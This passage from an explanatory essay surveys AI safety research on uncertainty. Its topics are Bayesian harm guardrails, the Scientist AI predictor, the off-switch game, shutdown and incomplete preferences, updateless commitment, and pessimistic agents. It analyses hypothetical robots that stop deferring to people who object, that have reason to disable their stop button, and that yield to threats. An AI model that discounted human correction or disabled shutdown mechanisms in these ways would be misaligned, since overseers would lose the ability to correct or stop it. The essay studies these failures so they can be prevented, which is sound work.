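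The guarantee holds only if the true theory has nonzero prior probability, so the argument needs a small world. At the bridge with the missing bolts, 100 readings left "weak" with a probability of about 0.01%. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps only "sound" and lets the robot cross, and the robot is destroyed.

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each with its own set of features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, so the true list was always among those it considered. If a single reward exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds each for every setting.

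With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. For the theorem to give 95% confidence here, α would have to be below about 0.00005. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the ordinary Bayesian average, and that one had no explosions when the permitted risk was low enough. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the most pessimistic plausible theory to the average when the agent's list of theories is complete.

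The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, along with computing the posterior, finding the most pessimistic theory quickly, turning a verbal description of harm into something a machine can estimate, and correcting for errors in all these estimates. Another open problem is finding bounds that need only partial theories, which might remove the requirement that one theory describe the whole world correctly. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), by one of the same authors, also identifies obtaining the Bayesian probabilities as the hard part.

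The guardrail may not learn what harm is, even from perfect records. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" make the same predictions until someone tampers with the sensors. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants these probabilities to come from a separate system, called Scientist AI, that makes predictions but has no goals. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes a prior over computer programs, much like Solomonoff's, and a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior. If the network treats a false hypothesis as plausible, the system may merely be too cautious. Bengio considers it much more dangerous to miss a plausible hypothesis,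 and suggests including every theory in the scientific literature, so that the system misses only theories that people have missed too. Including those theories would probably have saved the robot from the missing bolts, but it offers less protection against hazards that advanced AI creates for the first time.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the plan further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their training data would distinguish "someone claimed that the bridge is sound" from "the bridge is sound", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so that it doesn't learn to distort its forecasts to bring about some result.

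By their main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors. These arguments are plausible, but the researchers have not measured R or C.

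Unlike the guardrail theorem, this one doesn't require a true hypothesis, because it measures danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by what would really happen. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether that posterior reflects the relevant hazards. So the plan may prevent a predictor from hiding a danger, but it can't reveal one that the predictor's prior and data leave out.

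### Why would an agent let people switch it off?

Another safety argument relies on an agent's uncertainty about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which a robot wants to maximize a person's utility but isn't sure what that utility is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

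Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected utility of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting.

The gain from letting the person decide shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting her decide is worth 10(p − e), while acting is worth 20p − 10.

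| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Let a person decide who never errs | Let a person decide who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The robot prefers acting to asking when it estimates that the person is more likely than it is to be wrong. That can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also warn against simply making a robot very unsure of everything, because that would make it ineffective.

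The dangerous case is a robot that is certain of something false. Suppose its designers assumed that people care only about speed and cost. A shortcut through a playground is fast and cheap, so the robot is certain that taking it is worth +10. Its true value is −10, because people also care about the children there. When someone presses the stop button, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. If it estimates her error rate by Laplace's rule, eight objections in a row raise the estimate to 9/10. By the robot's calculation, letting her decide is then worth only 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1, and each further objection lowers that value, giving the robot less reason to listen to her.

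*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrated this kind of failure in simple models where programmers had misspecified the possible reward functions. A robot with a correct list of possible values can also stop deferring once it has learned all it can from watching people, but by then it should know what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore applies the case for deference only to agents that have well-founded uncertainty about their goals and a correct model of the people who correct them.

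According to the argument, the robot defers to the person because the person's decision gives it free information, which never lowers the expected value of a Bayesian agent's decision. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two reasons why an AI agent might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Giving up Bayesian reasoning doesn't repair the argument, because a maximin agent may pay to avoid free information.

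### Preferences with gaps

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the game to a robot that learns a person's utilities from her choices. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 choices, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred. Three methods that approximated the whole posterior led to similar decisions, including some to defer. However, the simulated people's utilities came from the same family as the robot's prior, so the robot's hypotheses suited them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reports an earlier stage of this work, assumes that the robot and the person share knowledge of the prior, but concedes that this is unlikely in reality.

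People's preferences can also be incomplete. Someone who values both speed and quiet may be unable to rank a fast, noisy route against a slow, quiet one. If the designers force her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the switch as an error, and if it is also certain of her utilities, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say she can't compare the routes, so that the robot learns a separate utility for each thing she values.

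Other researchers want the agent itself to have incomplete preferences. Elliott Thornley proves in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, even when this means giving up something they value. An agent that prefers to keep working has a reason to protect its ability to work. But if the delivery robot has no preference between stopping now and carrying on, and the promise of delivering a few more parcels doesn't create one, it has no reason to give up even one parcel to disable the button.

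But a missing preference doesn't determine what the robot will do. If disabling the button carries no penalty, a robot without a preference may disable it or leave it alone. In the version of the game with several utilities, Benavoli and colleagues have the robot take no action when it can't compare its options. Taking no action isn't always safe, for example when the robot is in the middle of a motorway.

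For shutdown, they recommend a strict order of priorities, in which the robot considers its task only when choosing among acts that obey the shutdown instruction. A large bonus for obeying would be less reliable, because if obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, the robot has a reason to disobey once more than ten tasks are at stake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also recommends separate rewards in strict order, after proving that no single reward can guarantee all five standard conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of problems.

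Strict priorities suit a clear instruction such as "shut down" better than a rule such as "never kill anyone", which would forbid driving because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. They change only the robot's preferences. A robot with strict priorities or incomplete preferences can still hold a single prior, and the robot in this work learns by ordinary Bayesian methods. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how the robot should update when its list of possible states changes.

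### Committing before knowing the possibilities

At the footbridge, choosing a policy in advance led to the same acts as waiting for the reading and conditioning on it. The two approaches can lead to different acts when someone else predicts the policy. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, which we can set on a one-lane bridge. A driver coming the other way predicts what the robot will do and then either keeps coming or backs up. The robot loses 10 in a crash, 1 if it backs up, and nothing if it goes first.

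If a robot car meets another driver on a one-lane road and decides on the spot what to do, it will back up for any driver who keeps coming, so every driver keeps coming. The robot can make the driver back up instead by committing never to back up itself. Agents that choose a policy using their early prior and stick to it are called updateless. Because the first agent to commit wins, each has a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before it has thought about what could go wrong.

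Suppose the robot committed to never backing up before considering that some drivers never back up, whatever they predict. If c is the share of such reckless drivers, the robot loses an average of 10c per meeting by never backing up, and 1 by backing up for everyone who keeps coming. Backing up is better if c is above 10%. If c is 20%, the robot loses 2 per meeting under its commitment instead of 1.

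A "closed-minded" agent keeps its commitment even when it discovers a possibility it had not considered, while an "open-minded" one asks which policy it should have chosen at the start, had it known of that possibility. For example, when a driver unexpectedly keeps coming, an open-minded robot thinks of reckless drivers, assigns them a prior probability and backs up if that prior is above 10%.

But an ordinary driver can foresee this and keep coming to make the robot think of reckless drivers. The authors show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and protect itself against this trick. They prefer following the best policy, which is reasonable in this example because a robot that falls for the trick loses 1 per meeting, while a closed-minded one loses 2. The choice still depends on the probability that the revised prior gives to reckless drivers. At 9%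 the robot should never back up, and at 11% it should, but there is no accepted rule for how probable it should consider a possibility that has just occurred to it.

### The dangers of standing pessimism

Agents that guard against the worst case are even easier to steer with an imagined threat than Bayesian agents are. Suppose someone threatens to destroy a depot worth 1,000 unless the robot hands over a parcel worth 20. If the robot's credal set includes a distribution in which the threat is certainly real, maximin makes it hand over the parcel, however weak the evidence. A Bayesian robot that gives the threat a probability of 0.1% expects to lose 1 by refusing, so it refuses. But if the threatened loss is 100,000, the Bayesian robot expects to lose 100 and hands over the parcel too. To resist such threats, it needs a limit on how bad it considers any outcome, or a policy of ignoring threats.

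Pessimism can also stop an agent from asking for help. In the off-switch game, suppose the probability that the action is good ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, and the person's error rate ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, acting is worth −4 and asking the person is worth 10 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −2, so a maximin robot switches itself off. A Bayesian robot that uses the midpoints, 0.6 and 0.25, asks, because it values asking at 3.5 and acting at 2. The maximin robot is safe but useless, and people may replace it with a less cautious one. The worst-case learner in the trap experiment had a milder version of this problem.

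### Can a broad prior and cautious utilities do the same job?

A Bayesian can reply that designers can get all this safety without sets of probabilities or worst-case rules, by giving the agent a broad prior and assigning disasters a lower utility. If losing the robot has a utility of −1,000 instead of −100, the robot will cross the footbridge only if the probability of a weak bridge is below about 0.6%. After a silent reading that probability is 2.4%, so the robot takes the detour. The slot-machine experiment also supports the reply, because the guardrail that used an ordinary Bayesian average prevented every explosion when its limit was strict.

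A broad prior can work very well. Suppose the robot had given missing bolts a prior probability of one in a million, and had known that a bridge with missing bolts sets off the alarm on 40% of readings. After 100 readings with 40 alarms, the posterior odds of missing bolts against "sound" would have been about 30 million to 1, and the robot would have stayed off the bridge.

Cautious utilities can't replace that missing hypothesis. Without it, the robot gave "weak" a probability of about 1 in 10,500 after the same readings. To keep it off the bridge, its designers would have had to set the utility of losing the robot below about −63,000. With that utility, the robot would also refuse to cross a bridge that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being weak. More readings like these would make it still more confident that the bridge was sound, so it would eventually cross despite that utility.

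The Bayesian's reply therefore works for hazards that the designers, or the agent, can describe well enough to predict what evidence those hazards would produce. For other hazards, Carey suggests relying on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module that makes the system follow shutdown commands. Quantilizers, which limit how far an agent departs from trusted behaviour, also give some protection that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. A stop button that cuts power to the robot's motors would work even if the robot were certain that the bridge was sound, as long as someone pressed it in time and the robot had not already disabled it.
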